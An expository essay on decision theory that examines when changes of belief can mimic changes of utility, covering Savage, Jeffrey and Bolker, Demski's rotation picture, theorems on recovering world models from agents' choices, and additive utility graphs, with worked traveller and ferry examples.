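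They stop cancelling if someone offers her a bet that pays $9 billion if the company fails and nothing if it succeeds. Before the evidence, the accurate founder values this bet at $8.1 billion and prefers it to the sale. The founder with the altered utilities values it at −8.4, because she expects the company to succeed, which would leave her with nothing. A utility function over outcomes may therefore have the same effect as a belief for one pair of actions but not for another pair with the same outcomes.

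### From utilities to beliefs

Now suppose the agent keeps its utility function u and we want it to choose as if it had u′. The only thing we can change is the prior, and it must satisfy

p′ᵢ × (Mu)ᵢ = c × pᵢ × (Mu′)ᵢ

in every world, for some positive number c. If (Mu)ᵢ and (Mu′)ᵢ have opposite signs in a world with positive probability, p′ᵢ would have to be negative, which is impossible. To see why in terms of behaviour, imagine an experiment that reveals the world for certain. The prior then no longer matters and the agent takes whichever action is better in that world. If u and u′ disagree about which one that is, no prior can reconcile them.

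The traveller would take the ferry if she valued a crossing at 9 instead of 8. The table shows how much better walking is than the ferry on each kind of day, for three values of a crossing.

| Day | Probability | Crossing worth 8 | Crossing worth 9 | Crossing worth 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, ferry cancelled | 0.149 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wet, ferry runs | 0.261 | −6 | −7 | −9 |
| Dry, ferry cancelled | 0.071 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
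| Dry, ferry runs | 0.519 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The signs in the columns for 8 and 9 agree, so a change of belief can replace this change of taste. We multiply the probability of a wet day with a running ferry by 7/6, halve the probability of a dry day with a running ferry, and rescale all four probabilities so that they sum to 1. Her probability of rain rises to 0.58 and her probability of a cancellation to 0.28. With a crossing still worth 8, taking the ferry now has an expected utility of 5.76 and walking has 5.37. She takes the ferry, and she would respond to any evidence about the rain or the ferry as a traveller with the new taste would.

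A change of belief can no longer replace the change of utility if a crossing is worth 11. A traveller who values a crossing at 11 will board the ferry even on a day she knows is dry, while one who values it at 8 will walk on such a day, whatever she believed the night before. The limit is 10, the value of a dry walk. At exactly 10, the two options tie on dry days when the ferry runs, and the imitating belief gives those days a probability of zero.

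If staying is an option again, the two travellers can choose differently even at 9. Suppose the ferry tickets have sold out. The traveller who has come to like the ferry more still prefers walking, at 6.72, to staying, at 5.5. The traveller with the altered beliefs expects only 5.37 from walking, so she stays. Her new belief about rain affects the choice between walking and staying, which a new taste for ferries doesn't. So with three or more actions, agreement about the best action in each world is not enough. For a change of belief to replace a change of utility whichever two actions are on offer, the change of utility must usually multiply all the differences between actions within a world by the same factor.

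The two donors in *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* have a similar problem. Autumn multiplied the value of successful alignment research by 10,000, while April instead raised its probability of success to 10%. In a choice between the research and one other cause, some belief of April's would match Autumn's new utility exactly, even after further evidence, but which belief would depend on the value of the other cause. April would need a probability of about 9.1% if that cause were worth very little compared with 10 billion lives, and 11% if it were worth 1.9 billion lives.

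### One decision or every decision

Imitating a single decision is much easier, because only the sign of the total has to be right. A traveller who values a crossing at 11 takes the ferry tonight, and so does one who values it at 8 but assigns twice the odds to rain. They choose differently only if they can learn something before deciding.

Whether a change of belief can replace a change of utility also depends on what the agent can learn before choosing. Suppose the traveller will see whether it is raining before she chooses between walking and the ferry, but will have no other information about the ferry. What she sees then changes the probabilities of the two kinds of wet day by the same factor, so only the sum of their weighted leads matters. The same is true of the two kinds of dry day. With a crossing worth 11, walking is still better on average on dry days, since the ferry might not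 run. Both sums therefore have the same signs as for a crossing worth 8, and raising her probability of rain to 0.91 reproduces all her choices. This no longer works if she can also telephone the ferry company to find out whether the ferry is running.

Even for a single decision, a change of belief cannot always replace a change of utility. Suppose an inn next door is worth 5 to the traveller in any weather, compared with 5.5 for staying where she is. A change in her utility function could lead her to move to the inn, but no change in her beliefs about the weather or the ferry could, because moving is worse than staying in every world.

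In the other direction, a doctor with the old beliefs who preferred patients not to recover would withhold the medicine from an untested patient, as would a doctor with the new beliefs who wanted them to recover. But if a test showed that the patient had A, the first doctor would still withhold the medicine and the second would give it. If the probability of A were 0.375, the medicine would not change the patient's overall chance of recovery. The doctor would then have no reason to prefer either action before a test, whatever utilities she gave the two outcomes, but a small change in her beliefs would give her one.

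### Beliefs about what the actions lead to

So far we have changed only the probabilities of the worlds and kept M fixed. The commenter thought it reasonable to treat M as known in advance. For example, if a world is a program that takes an action and returns an outcome, possibly at random, then anyone who knows which program is running knows what each action leads to. But an agent can also be wrong about the effects of its actions, and such false beliefs can overcome the obstacle of opposite signs.

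A doctor who wants patients not to recover, and knows what the medicine does, behaves like a doctor who wants them to recover but has its effects backwards. The same trick works for any change of utility, provided that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. We keep the prior and choose new outcome probabilities for each action, so that the new matrix M′ satisfies

M′u = c × Mu′.

The entries of M′ are differences between probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, but we can make c as small as we need. Mixtures of the agent's best and worst outcomes are enough to produce the required leads.

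We can get the same result without changing M if the agent cannot distinguish some of the worlds before it acts. The commenter mentioned this possibility but did not work out the details. If two worlds give every observation the same probability, only the sum of their weighted leads affects the agent's choices. If action 1 is better in one of them and worse in the other, shifting probability between them can give the sum either sign.

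Suppose the traveller comes to believe that the ferry sails only on high tides, and that half of these flood the coast path and make a dry day's walk as bad as a wet one. She cannot see the path before she sets out. On a dry day when the ferry runs, walking is then worth an average of 6 to her and a crossing 8, so she boards. To match the traveller who values a crossing at 11 in every choice between walking and the ferry, she must also change her beliefs about the weather and the ferry:

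| Day | Original probability | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, ferry cancelled | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Wet, ferry runs | 0.261 | 0.449 |
| Dry, ferry cancelled | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| Dry, ferry runs | 0.519 | 0.298 |

This imitation lasts only as long as the traveller learns nothing from the results of her actions. In the commenter's model, the agent observes something, acts and receives an outcome, but does not use it as evidence in later choices. A traveller who walked on several dry days while the ferry was running would find the path clear and lose her belief in the floods, whereas someone who preferred the ferry to a dry walk would have no reason to change her mind.

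Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worried that people might mistake an agent's different values for false beliefs, and that insisting on correcting the supposed errors would be a form of "value imperialism". The signs of the leads rule out some of these misreadings. If the traveller boards the ferry on a day she knows is dry, an observer who assumes that she values a dry walk more than a crossing cannot explain her choice by a mistake about the weather. The observer would have to suppose that she is wrong about the walk itself, perhaps because she believes the path is flooded, and could test that explanation by showing her the path.

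## Do an agent's choices reveal which part is belief and which is utility?

Choices alone do not separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities. An observer can recover the beliefs only by assuming something about the utilities. Leonard Savage assumed in 1954 that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Richard Jeffrey dropped this assumption, and in his theory the agent's preferences do not fully determine its probabilities. Recent work recovers a whole causal network from an agent's choices by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's goal.

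### Savage's unique probability

In Savage's theory, a state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, a consequence is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. The agent ranks all possible acts. To find out whether the traveller considers rain more probable than a cancellation, Savage would let her choose between a bet on rain and a bet on a cancellation, both with the same prize. If she prefers the bet on rain, she considers rain more probable.

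This method measures belief only if her answer does not depend on the prize. Savage made that an axiom. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on another event to win a cup of coffee must have the same preference when the prize is a car. Another axiom requires the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. A third requires that the agent can divide the states as finely as it likes, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses. The observer can then compare rain with events of any probability. If the traveller is indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on drawing one of 41 marked balls from an urn of 100, her probability of rain is 0.41. Only one probability function agrees with all such comparisons, and once the observer has it, they can work out her utilities from her choices between lotteries.

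The probability is unique only among pairs in which utility does not depend on the state. Suppose money is worth twice as much to the traveller on a wet day, because she would spend it on a taxi. If a prize is worth 1 to her on a dry day, a bet on rain is worth 0.41 × 2 = 0.82. A bet on the urn, which pays with probability p in any weather, is worth

p × (0.41 × 2 + 0.59 × 1) = 1.41p.

She is indifferent when p is 0.58. Her preferences between money bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so his theorem gives her a probability of 0.58 for rain, although she believes it is 0.41. Doubling her odds of rain earlier also gave 0.58.

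The game theorist Robert Aumann put this objection to Savage in a 1971 letter (Aumann, 1987). He describes a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet on her survival or on a fair coin landing heads, and either bet would win him the same sum. The money would mean little to him without her, so he bets on her survival. Savage's method implies that he considers her survival more likely than heads, but he considers them equally likely. If the money would be worth a quarter as much to him after her death, the method gives her survival a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The error arises because her death changes how much the money would add to his utility. His grief alone would not cause it, since grief would lower the value of winning and of losing by the same amount.

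Savage granted that the difficulty was real. He replied that a consequence should include everything that matters to the man, so having the money with his wife alive and having it after her death are different consequences. But his theory needs an act for every way of assigning consequences to states, including one that gives the man the money and his wife's company in the state where the operation kills her. Savage was willing to consider such acts. The traveller would likewise have to rank an act that gives her a dry walk in the rain.

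This reply saves the axioms, but it does not show that the resulting probabilities are the agent's beliefs. If utilities may vary with the state, other beliefs fit the same ranking, by the identity that Baccelli applied to Savage's theorem. The choices reveal Savage's probability only if we first assume that utilities are constant across states.

### Jeffrey's desirability

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without separate states and consequences. The agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own actions, and it need not consider any it thinks impossible. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the expected utility given that A is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average:

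V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings have this form. His axioms contain a test for equal probability that uses no prizes. The test compares two incompatible, equally desirable propositions, A and B, using a third, C, that is incompatible with both and either better or worse. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B are equally probable, because each shifts the average away from C's desirability by the same amount. The test works only for equally desirable propositions. When propositions differ in desirability, the same ranking can fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities.

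If P and V fit an agent's ranking, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive.
- cV(A) + d is positive for every A with positive probability.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true.

The last two conditions keep the new probabilities positive and make them sum to 1. The condition on ad − bc preserves the ranking, because

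V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / ((cV(A) + d) × (cV(B) + d)),

so the new difference has the same sign as the old one. If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay as they were, and the utilities only change scale. Any other value of c changes the beliefs.

Suppose one of two events must happen, each with probability 0.5, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

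| | Good event | Bad event |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old desirability | 1 | −1 |
| New probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New desirability | 2/3 | −2 |

The good event is still the better one. The average desirability is still 0 because the new version of the agent considers the good event more likely but counts a loss three times as much as a gain. With only these two events, c could be any number between −1 and 1, so the good event could have any probability between 0 and 1.

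The range of the agent's desirabilities limits c. If the desirabilities are unbounded above and below, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so the probabilities are unique. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions unbounded utility as one way to restore uniqueness. The other is to take judgments that one proposition is more probable than another as basic data, which requires the agent to report something besides its preferences.

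Savage's theory and Jeffrey's are closer than their starting points suggest. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) fix one act in Savage's model, so that each state determines a consequence. Events can then be ranked by desirability, as in Jeffrey's theory, and some of the axioms for this ranking resemble Bolker's. A probability and a utility still represent the ranking.

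### The transformation as a rotation

Vladimir Nesov observed in 2009 that one can mix probability and utility in different proportions and still express the same preferences. Abram Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* turns this into a picture, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event becomes an arrow from the origin of a graph. Its horizontal coordinate is P, its vertical coordinate is Q = P × V, and its slope is therefore V. To find the arrow for "A or B", when A and B are incompatible, we add the arrows for A and B. In these coordinates, the formulas above become

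P′ = dP + cQ and Q′ = bP + aQ.

This is a linear change of coordinates. It can stretch or rotate the picture, and rotating it exchanges some probability for utility. The ranking by slope stays the same as long as every arrow still points to the right, meaning every probability is still positive.

In Demski's example, an agent can take a left or a right path and does not know whether it is in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The agent gives all four combinations of world and path the same probability. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives these numbers.

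| World and path | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The post gives a gap of 0.9 between the paths in Right World, but the formulas give 1.45. Going left has a desirability of 0.25 before the rotation and 0.97 after it. Going right has −0.25 before and 0.29 after, so the agent goes left in both cases. But after the rotation, the agent's choice is evidence about the world, because the probability of Right World is 0.75 if it goes left and 0.31 if it goes right.

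A commenter asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact like this. Demski agreed that it was peculiar and said he had not expected it until he worked through the example. Savage's axioms rule out such a rotation, but Demski thought they did so by cheating. Another commenter doubted that the result was more than a trick, since one can write a utility function as a ratio and call the denominator "probability" without having to read it as belief. Traders do something similar in practice when they price assets with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine the chance of an event with the value of money if it happens. They reason with these numbers as they would with any other probabilities.

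New evidence does not help separate the two versions. After the agent learns E, each version ranks A by the desirability of "A and E", and both give the same ranking of all such propositions.

### The traveller's transformed beliefs

We can apply the transformation to the traveller if she assigns probabilities to her own actions, as Jeffrey's theory requires. Suppose she considers all three equally likely, whatever the weather. Her average desirability is then 6.15. We take a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.1, which makes d about 0.385.

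| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of walking | 6.72 | 6.36 |
| Desirability of the ferry | 6.24 | 6.19 |
| Desirability of staying | 5.5 | 5.88 |
| Rain, if she walks | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Rain, if she takes the ferry | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Rain, if she stays | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cancellation, given a front and rain | 0.5 | 0.413 |
| Cancellation, given a front and no rain | 0.5 | 0.436 |

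Her ranking of the three actions is the same, but her beliefs no longer fit her network, because rain and cancellation are no longer independent given the front. In general, independence requires the probability of each combination to be a product of one factor for rain and one for the ferry. The transformation multiplies each probability by cV + d. Averaged over her actions, this multiplier is 1.168 on a dry day when the ferry runs, and it falls by 0.267 if it rains and by another 0.267 if the company cancels. Because these reductions add, the multiplier cannot be split into a rain factor times a ferry factor, and the independence is lost.

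The transformed beliefs also connect her decision to the weather. With a node for the decision, the original network has two arrows, and its tables contain seven numbers. The transformed network needs at least five arrows: the original two, one between rain and the ferry, one between the decision and rain, and one between the decision and the ferry. Its tables contain 15 numbers. The utility function is no simpler, since it still depends on the decision, the rain and the ferry.

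This suggests that an observer should prefer the pair with the simplest graph among all those that fit the choices. In this example the rule correctly selects c = 0, but it cannot distinguish between the rival pairs from Savage's theory. Someone who has twice the traveller's odds of rain and half the traveller's utilities on wet days always makes the same choices as the traveller. Doubling the odds of rain in every world changes the tables for the front and the rain but adds no arrow, and the utility function depends on the same variables as before, so the two pairs have equal numbers of arrows and table entries. Only the second pair makes staying worth less on a wet day than on a dry one, and an observer who rejects it for that reason is relying on Savage's assumption again.

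The rule can also select the wrong pair, depending on what the observer counts. The traveller's choices fit a belief that all eight worlds are equally likely, if her utilities are adjusted to compensate. The belief network then has no arrows. This version has four arrows in total, counting those into the utility node, and the true one has five, so an observer who counts arrows would select the wrong version. An observer who counts table entries would select the true one, which has 17 numbers rather than 27, because assuming equal probabilities doubles the size of the utility table. The rule may also fail because some agents really have complicated beliefs. If a superstitious traveller believed that her choice to walk was a sign of good weather, with exactly the transformed probabilities above, the rule would attribute the simpler beliefs to her and miss the superstition.

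Knowing how she reasons would help more. The two columns of the table agree only if she uses evidential decision theory, which counts her choice as evidence. Under causal decision theory, the transformed traveller would ignore that evidence and use the same probabilities for every action, 0.33 for rain and 0.16 for a cancellation. Walking would then be worth 5.97, staying 5.88 and the ferry 5.68. If the coast path were closed, the transformed traveller would stay, but the original traveller would take the ferry. So if an observer knows that an agent reasons causally and treats its choice as having no influence on the weather, this transformed pair no longer fits.

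### Why minds might keep beliefs and values apart

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asks why people think in terms of one division between beliefs and values if the same preferences allow many. Dai splits this into two questions. The first is why preferences have the structure of expected utility at all. That structure depends on the Independence axiom, under which what you want in one possible world does not depend on what would happen in the others. The second is why, given that structure, we represent it with a probability function and a utility function.

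Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions could represent the agent's preference ranking equally well. In the example with the good and bad events, we can add 2 to both desirabilities, multiply by the probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives a second probability function with the values 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing it by the first gives 1.5 for the good event and 0.5 for the bad one, so the two functions together contain the whole ranking, and there is no more reason to treat one as the agent's beliefs than the other.

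Dai thinks the question matters because people treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on an idealised version of human preferences, correcting people's mistaken beliefs but respecting their values. Such a design requires a way to tell beliefs from values. Nesov replied that the choice of representation makes no difference to behaviour. Dai answered that if the choice should not matter, that is an argument against the proposal.

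Dai offers two tentative explanations for the usual division between beliefs and utility. An agent with two probability functions would have to update both after each observation, whereas an agent with a utility function over complete worlds updates only its probabilities. And if people share a prior and confine their differences to utility, they can tell each other their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. The traveller's network supports the first explanation. Her original beliefs need 7 numbers and the transformed ones need 15, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to keep the division that preserves independence. But both explanations concern convenience, and they would not tell an observer how a particular agent had divided its preferences.

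The replies to Dai include a case that is hard to divide into belief and desire. Someone pokes a dog with a hot poker each time it barks, and the dog stops barking. One commenter said the dog had acquired the belief that barking leads to pain, while its desire to avoid pain hadn't changed. Another thought it more likely that the connections leading to the bark had weakened, in which case nothing in the dog corresponds to the belief or the desire. The first commenter answered that the division helps predict what the dog will do even if nobody could find it in the brain.

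### Beliefs do more than produce choices

The argument so far has treated choices as the only evidence. Some philosophers go further and define an agent's beliefs as whatever probabilities best fit its choices. Christensen (2001) rejects this in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, where he calls the disputed principle Representation Accuracy. It holds that if an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probabilities and utilities, those are the agent's actual beliefs and utilities. Standard arguments that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability start with claims about which preferences are rational, then use this principle to reach a conclusion about beliefs. Christensen thinks these arguments can do without it, because their conclusion concerns only ideally rational agents, while the principle covers all agents.

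Christensen cites Lyle Zynda's argument that belief functions that break the laws of probability can fit the same preferences if they combine with utility in an unusual way. For instance, we could replace the traveller's probabilities for rain and no rain with their squares, 0.17 and 0.35, and weight utilities by the square roots of those numbers, and all her choices would stay the same. Zynda concluded that the usual representation has only practical advantages.

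Christensen's own, broader objection is that beliefs explain many things besides choices between options. An athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. A forecaster becomes more confident of rain because she has changed her mind about the position of a weather system. People become afraid when they come to believe a stranger is in the house, and patients improve because they believe they have taken an effective drug. If we define belief by its effect on preferences, it is a mystery why the same belief should also go with fear, inference and recovery.

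Frank Ramsey, who proposed one of the first definitions of this kind, said he was interested in belief as a basis for action. Christensen answers that people do not have one set of beliefs for acting and another for everything else. He also describes a being that represents the world by degrees of confidence but has no preferences. If a person came to care about fewer and fewer things, nothing suggests that all their beliefs would vanish with the last preference. One might reply that such a being would still be disposed to choose in certain ways if it acquired preferences. Christensen responds that it might be unable to acquire any, or might lose its beliefs in the process.

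These arguments defeat the definition and point to more evidence that an observer can use, though not all of it helps to separate belief from utility. Fear of a stranger in the house mixes probability with utility, much as a bet does, because it depends on how likely the stranger is and on how bad meeting one would be. Forecasts and inferences separate the two better. In the earlier example of the traveller advising a friend, two versions of her made identical choices but reported different probabilities of rain (0.41 and 0.58).

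### Recovering a network from choices under interventions

An observer who knows an agent's utility function can ask what the agent's choices reveal about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that chooses well under many changes to its environment must have learned at least an approximate causal Bayesian network of that environment.

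They describe the environment by a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility node. They make these assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables the environment contains.
- The decision does not affect any variable that affects utility, other than through utility itself.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities of the environment, so no single action is best in every world.
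- The agent is told how the environment has changed, and chooses well after every change in a large class.

The class consists of *local interventions* and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it at "true" or swapping "true" and "false". A mixture is a random choice among several local interventions, with stated probabilities. The observer can describe all of these without knowing the graph.

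The traveller's problem meets the assumptions, and we can use it to show how the proof works. To keep it short, we leave out the option of staying. Suppose that, with probability q, something forces a front and rain but leaves the ferry alone. Otherwise, something forces a dry day on which the ferry runs. Let p be the probability of cancellation given a front. In the first case, the ferry leads walking by 8(1 − p) − 2, and in the second, walking leads by 2. The traveller is indifferent when

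q × (8(1 − p) − 2) = (1 − q) × 2, or q = 1 / (4(1 − p)).

The observer varies q and finds that the agent switches from walking to taking the ferry at q = 0.5, so p is 0.5. When there is no front, she switches at q = 0.278, which means p is 0.1, so the front affects the ferry. If the observer instead forces a front and a dry day, and mixes this with a wet day on which the ferry runs, p is again 0.5. Rain therefore has no effect on the ferry once the front is fixed, and the graph needs no arrow between rain and the ferry.

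The general proof applies the same method to every variable that can affect utility. The observer fixes all the other variables, finds the switching point and solves for one entry of the table. The observer works outward from the utility node, because the effect of a more distant variable passes through tables that must already be known. To find the probability s of a front, the observer forces only the ferry, recovers the 0.41 probability of rain from the traveller's choices, and solves 0.2 + 0.7s = 0.41 to get s = 0.3. The interventions also let the observer find the direction of the arrows, which the joint distribution alone could not determine.

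The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are environments with finely balanced numbers, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The agent's choices need not be perfect. *Regret* is the expected utility that an agent loses by not making the best choice. When regret is small, the error in the recovered tables grows in proportion to the regret. If the traveller could lose up to 0.1, she might switch anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525, and the observer would put p between 0.47 and 0.52. With more regret, weak causal links disappear from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a decision between two options. They recovered the graphs and probabilities from simulated choices and measured how the errors changed with the permitted regret.

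They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal network can choose with low regret under these interventions, for any utility function over the same variables. So an agent that has learned to pursue one goal well under enough of these interventions has the information it would need to pursue any other goal over those variables.

The assumption of a known utility function matters because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices. An observer who doesn't know the utilities can learn something about them by randomizing. Suppose the observer sets every variable, choosing at random between a dry and a wet day with the ferry running, and the traveller switches to walking when the dry day has a probability of 0.75. Walking's advantage in utility on the dry day is then a third of the ferry's advantage on the wet one. But this inference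 assumes that she takes the stated probabilities at face value. A traveller who gave every wet day double weight, even in a lottery with stated odds, would choose exactly like one whose utilities doubled on wet days. No intervention could tell them apart, so the observer would still need to know her utilities.

### Recovering a model from choices under many goals

A second theorem varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other. The observer gives it a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, or completing either of two such sequences. The *depth* of a goal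 is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an observer who wants to know the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent has to return to s and try the action n times, aiming either for s′ to follow at most r times or for it to follow more than r times. Raising r makes the first goal easier and the second harder, so a good agent switches from the second to the first when r reaches the median number of times s′ would follow. Its actions show which goal it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the chance that s′ follows at most twice is 0.38 and the chance that it follows at most three times is 0.65, so the agent switches at r = 3. Any true probability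 between about 0.26 and 0.36 would give the same result, and more attempts narrow that range.

If the true probability is p, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 for goals of depth 50 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it stays within δ on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For p = 0.01 and depth 50, the bound on the error is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so such an agent need not know whether the event is possible.

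Agents that pursue only immediate results are another exception. To reach a given state in the next step, an agent needs to know only which action makes that state most likely, and the same action can be best under very different probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are all optimal.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience, repeating the training ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals that the agent could handle with low average regret. This is some evidence that the procedure can work on imperfect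 agents, but the environment was small and the agents could see all of it.

The recovered model contains less causal information than the network from the 2024 theorem. If the state consists of two variables that change together, such as the front and the rain, the probabilities of the next state usually do not show which one influences the other. An agent can pursue any of the goals without knowing this. It needs this knowledge only if something intervenes on one of the variables. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

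Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives the choices from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and the choices, and their procedure derives the model from the choices and the goal. In each case, two of the three determine the third, within the limits of the method, but the choices alone determine neither the model nor the goal.

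They also explain why their result differs from Savage's. His theorem can attribute beliefs and utilities to an agent that has learned nothing, because some pair will fit even random choices. Their theorem concerns the real environment, and the agent's success shows that its choices contain information about that environment. The model recovered from its choices may still differ from what the agent believes, and the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A variant of the theorem comes closer to recovering the agent's beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than the true one, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. The variant assumes that the agent has a model, but it requires only the agent's chosen actions, whereas Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of all possible acts.

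Later papers adjust both theorems. Richens and Everitt expected their result to also hold when the agent's decision affects the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title indicates that it extends the result to this case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), like Richens and Everitt, treats an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls the agent "robustly capable" if all those policies are optimal.

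*World Models in Pieces* (2026) criticizes the 2025 theorem for requiring one failure rate across all goals, since real agents are better at some tasks than at others. It defines a separate set of goals for each transition from one state to another, and bounds the error for that transition by the agent's performance on those goals. It also tests for a very low failure rate on short goals, instead of allowing a higher failure rate and relying on extremely long goals. An observer can then trust the parts of the recovered model that concern what the agent does well, without assuming anything about the rest.

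## Can a utility function be factored like a Bayesian network?

We can often break a utility function into small pieces and draw them as a graph, as we can with a joint distribution, but the pieces usually add instead of multiplying. Large problems need structure of this kind, since every possible world could have its own utility. In *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995), the computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove asked whether independence could make utilities as manageable as it makes probabilities.

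### Sums instead of products

Two groups of variables, X and Y, are *additively independent* if the agent's preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities for X and the probabilities for Y, and not on any correlation between the two. This is true exactly when utility is a sum with one term for each group:

u(X, Y) = f(X) + g(Y).

In Bacchus and Grove's example, an agent gives utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely has expected utility 2. A second lottery, which gives an even chance of both or neither, has expected utility 2.5. Each lottery offers an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, but the agent prefers the second, so health and wealth are not additively independent. If having both had utility 3, the utilities of health and wealth would add,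 and both lotteries would have expected utility 1.5.

Two variables are additively independent if the agent doesn't care whether they are correlated, so they can be additively independent even when the agent believes they are probabilistically dependent. For example, an agent can be sure that health and wealth go together and still have a utility function that is the sum of a term for each.

The traveller's utility is not a sum of separate terms for her decision, the rain and the ferry, because rain costs her 8 if she walks and nothing otherwise. But once we fix the decision a, it is a sum of a rain term and a cancellation term:

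u(a, R, C) = f(a, R) + g(a, C).

For walking, the rain term is 10 or 2 and the cancellation term is 0. For the ferry, the rain term is 0 and the cancellation term is 8 or 0. Staying has a constant utility of 5.5, which we can put in either term. Rain and cancellation are therefore *conditionally* additively independent, given the decision. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, her expected utilities depend only on P(R) and P(C). This is why the second traveller, who thought rain and cancellations were unrelated, got the same three expected utilities.

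### An exact graph, and what it leaves out

Bacchus and Grove proved that every utility function has an undirected graph that displays its conditional additive independencies exactly. If all the variables are divided into three groups, X, Y and Z, then X and Y are additively independent given Z if and only if every path in the graph from X to Y passes through Z. A link between two variables means that the agent cares about their correlation when all the other variables have fixed values. The traveller's graph links the decision to the rain and to the ferry, and the front has no links.

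The same graph gives the terms of the sum, one for each maximal clique. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. The traveller's maximal cliques are {decision, rain} and {decision, ferry}, which match the two terms above. The proof uses the following lemma: if we can write a utility function without any term that contains both x and y, and can also write it without any term that contains both z and w, then we can write it without either kind of term. So if we can drop each of several links on its own, we can drop them all together.

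An undirected graph cannot always represent probabilistic independence exactly. In the fire-alarm network, fire and tampering are independent until the agent learns about the alarm, and dependent afterwards. An undirected graph that links them fails to show their initial independence, while one that links each of them only to the alarm wrongly makes them independent given the alarm. Utility avoids this problem because conditional additive independence is defined with every variable outside the two groups held fixed, so nothing corresponds to leaving the alarm unknown. Bacchus and Grove therefore warn against overstating the contrast, since their notion of independence is rather weak.

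A utility function can also be simpler than its graph shows. Suppose a host with ten friends gets 1 unit of utility for each pair of friends who both come to dinner. Every pair affects the utility, so the graph links every friend to every other and has a single clique of ten. The graph alone doesn't rule out needing a table of all 1,024 possible guest lists, although 45 numbers, one for each pair, are enough.

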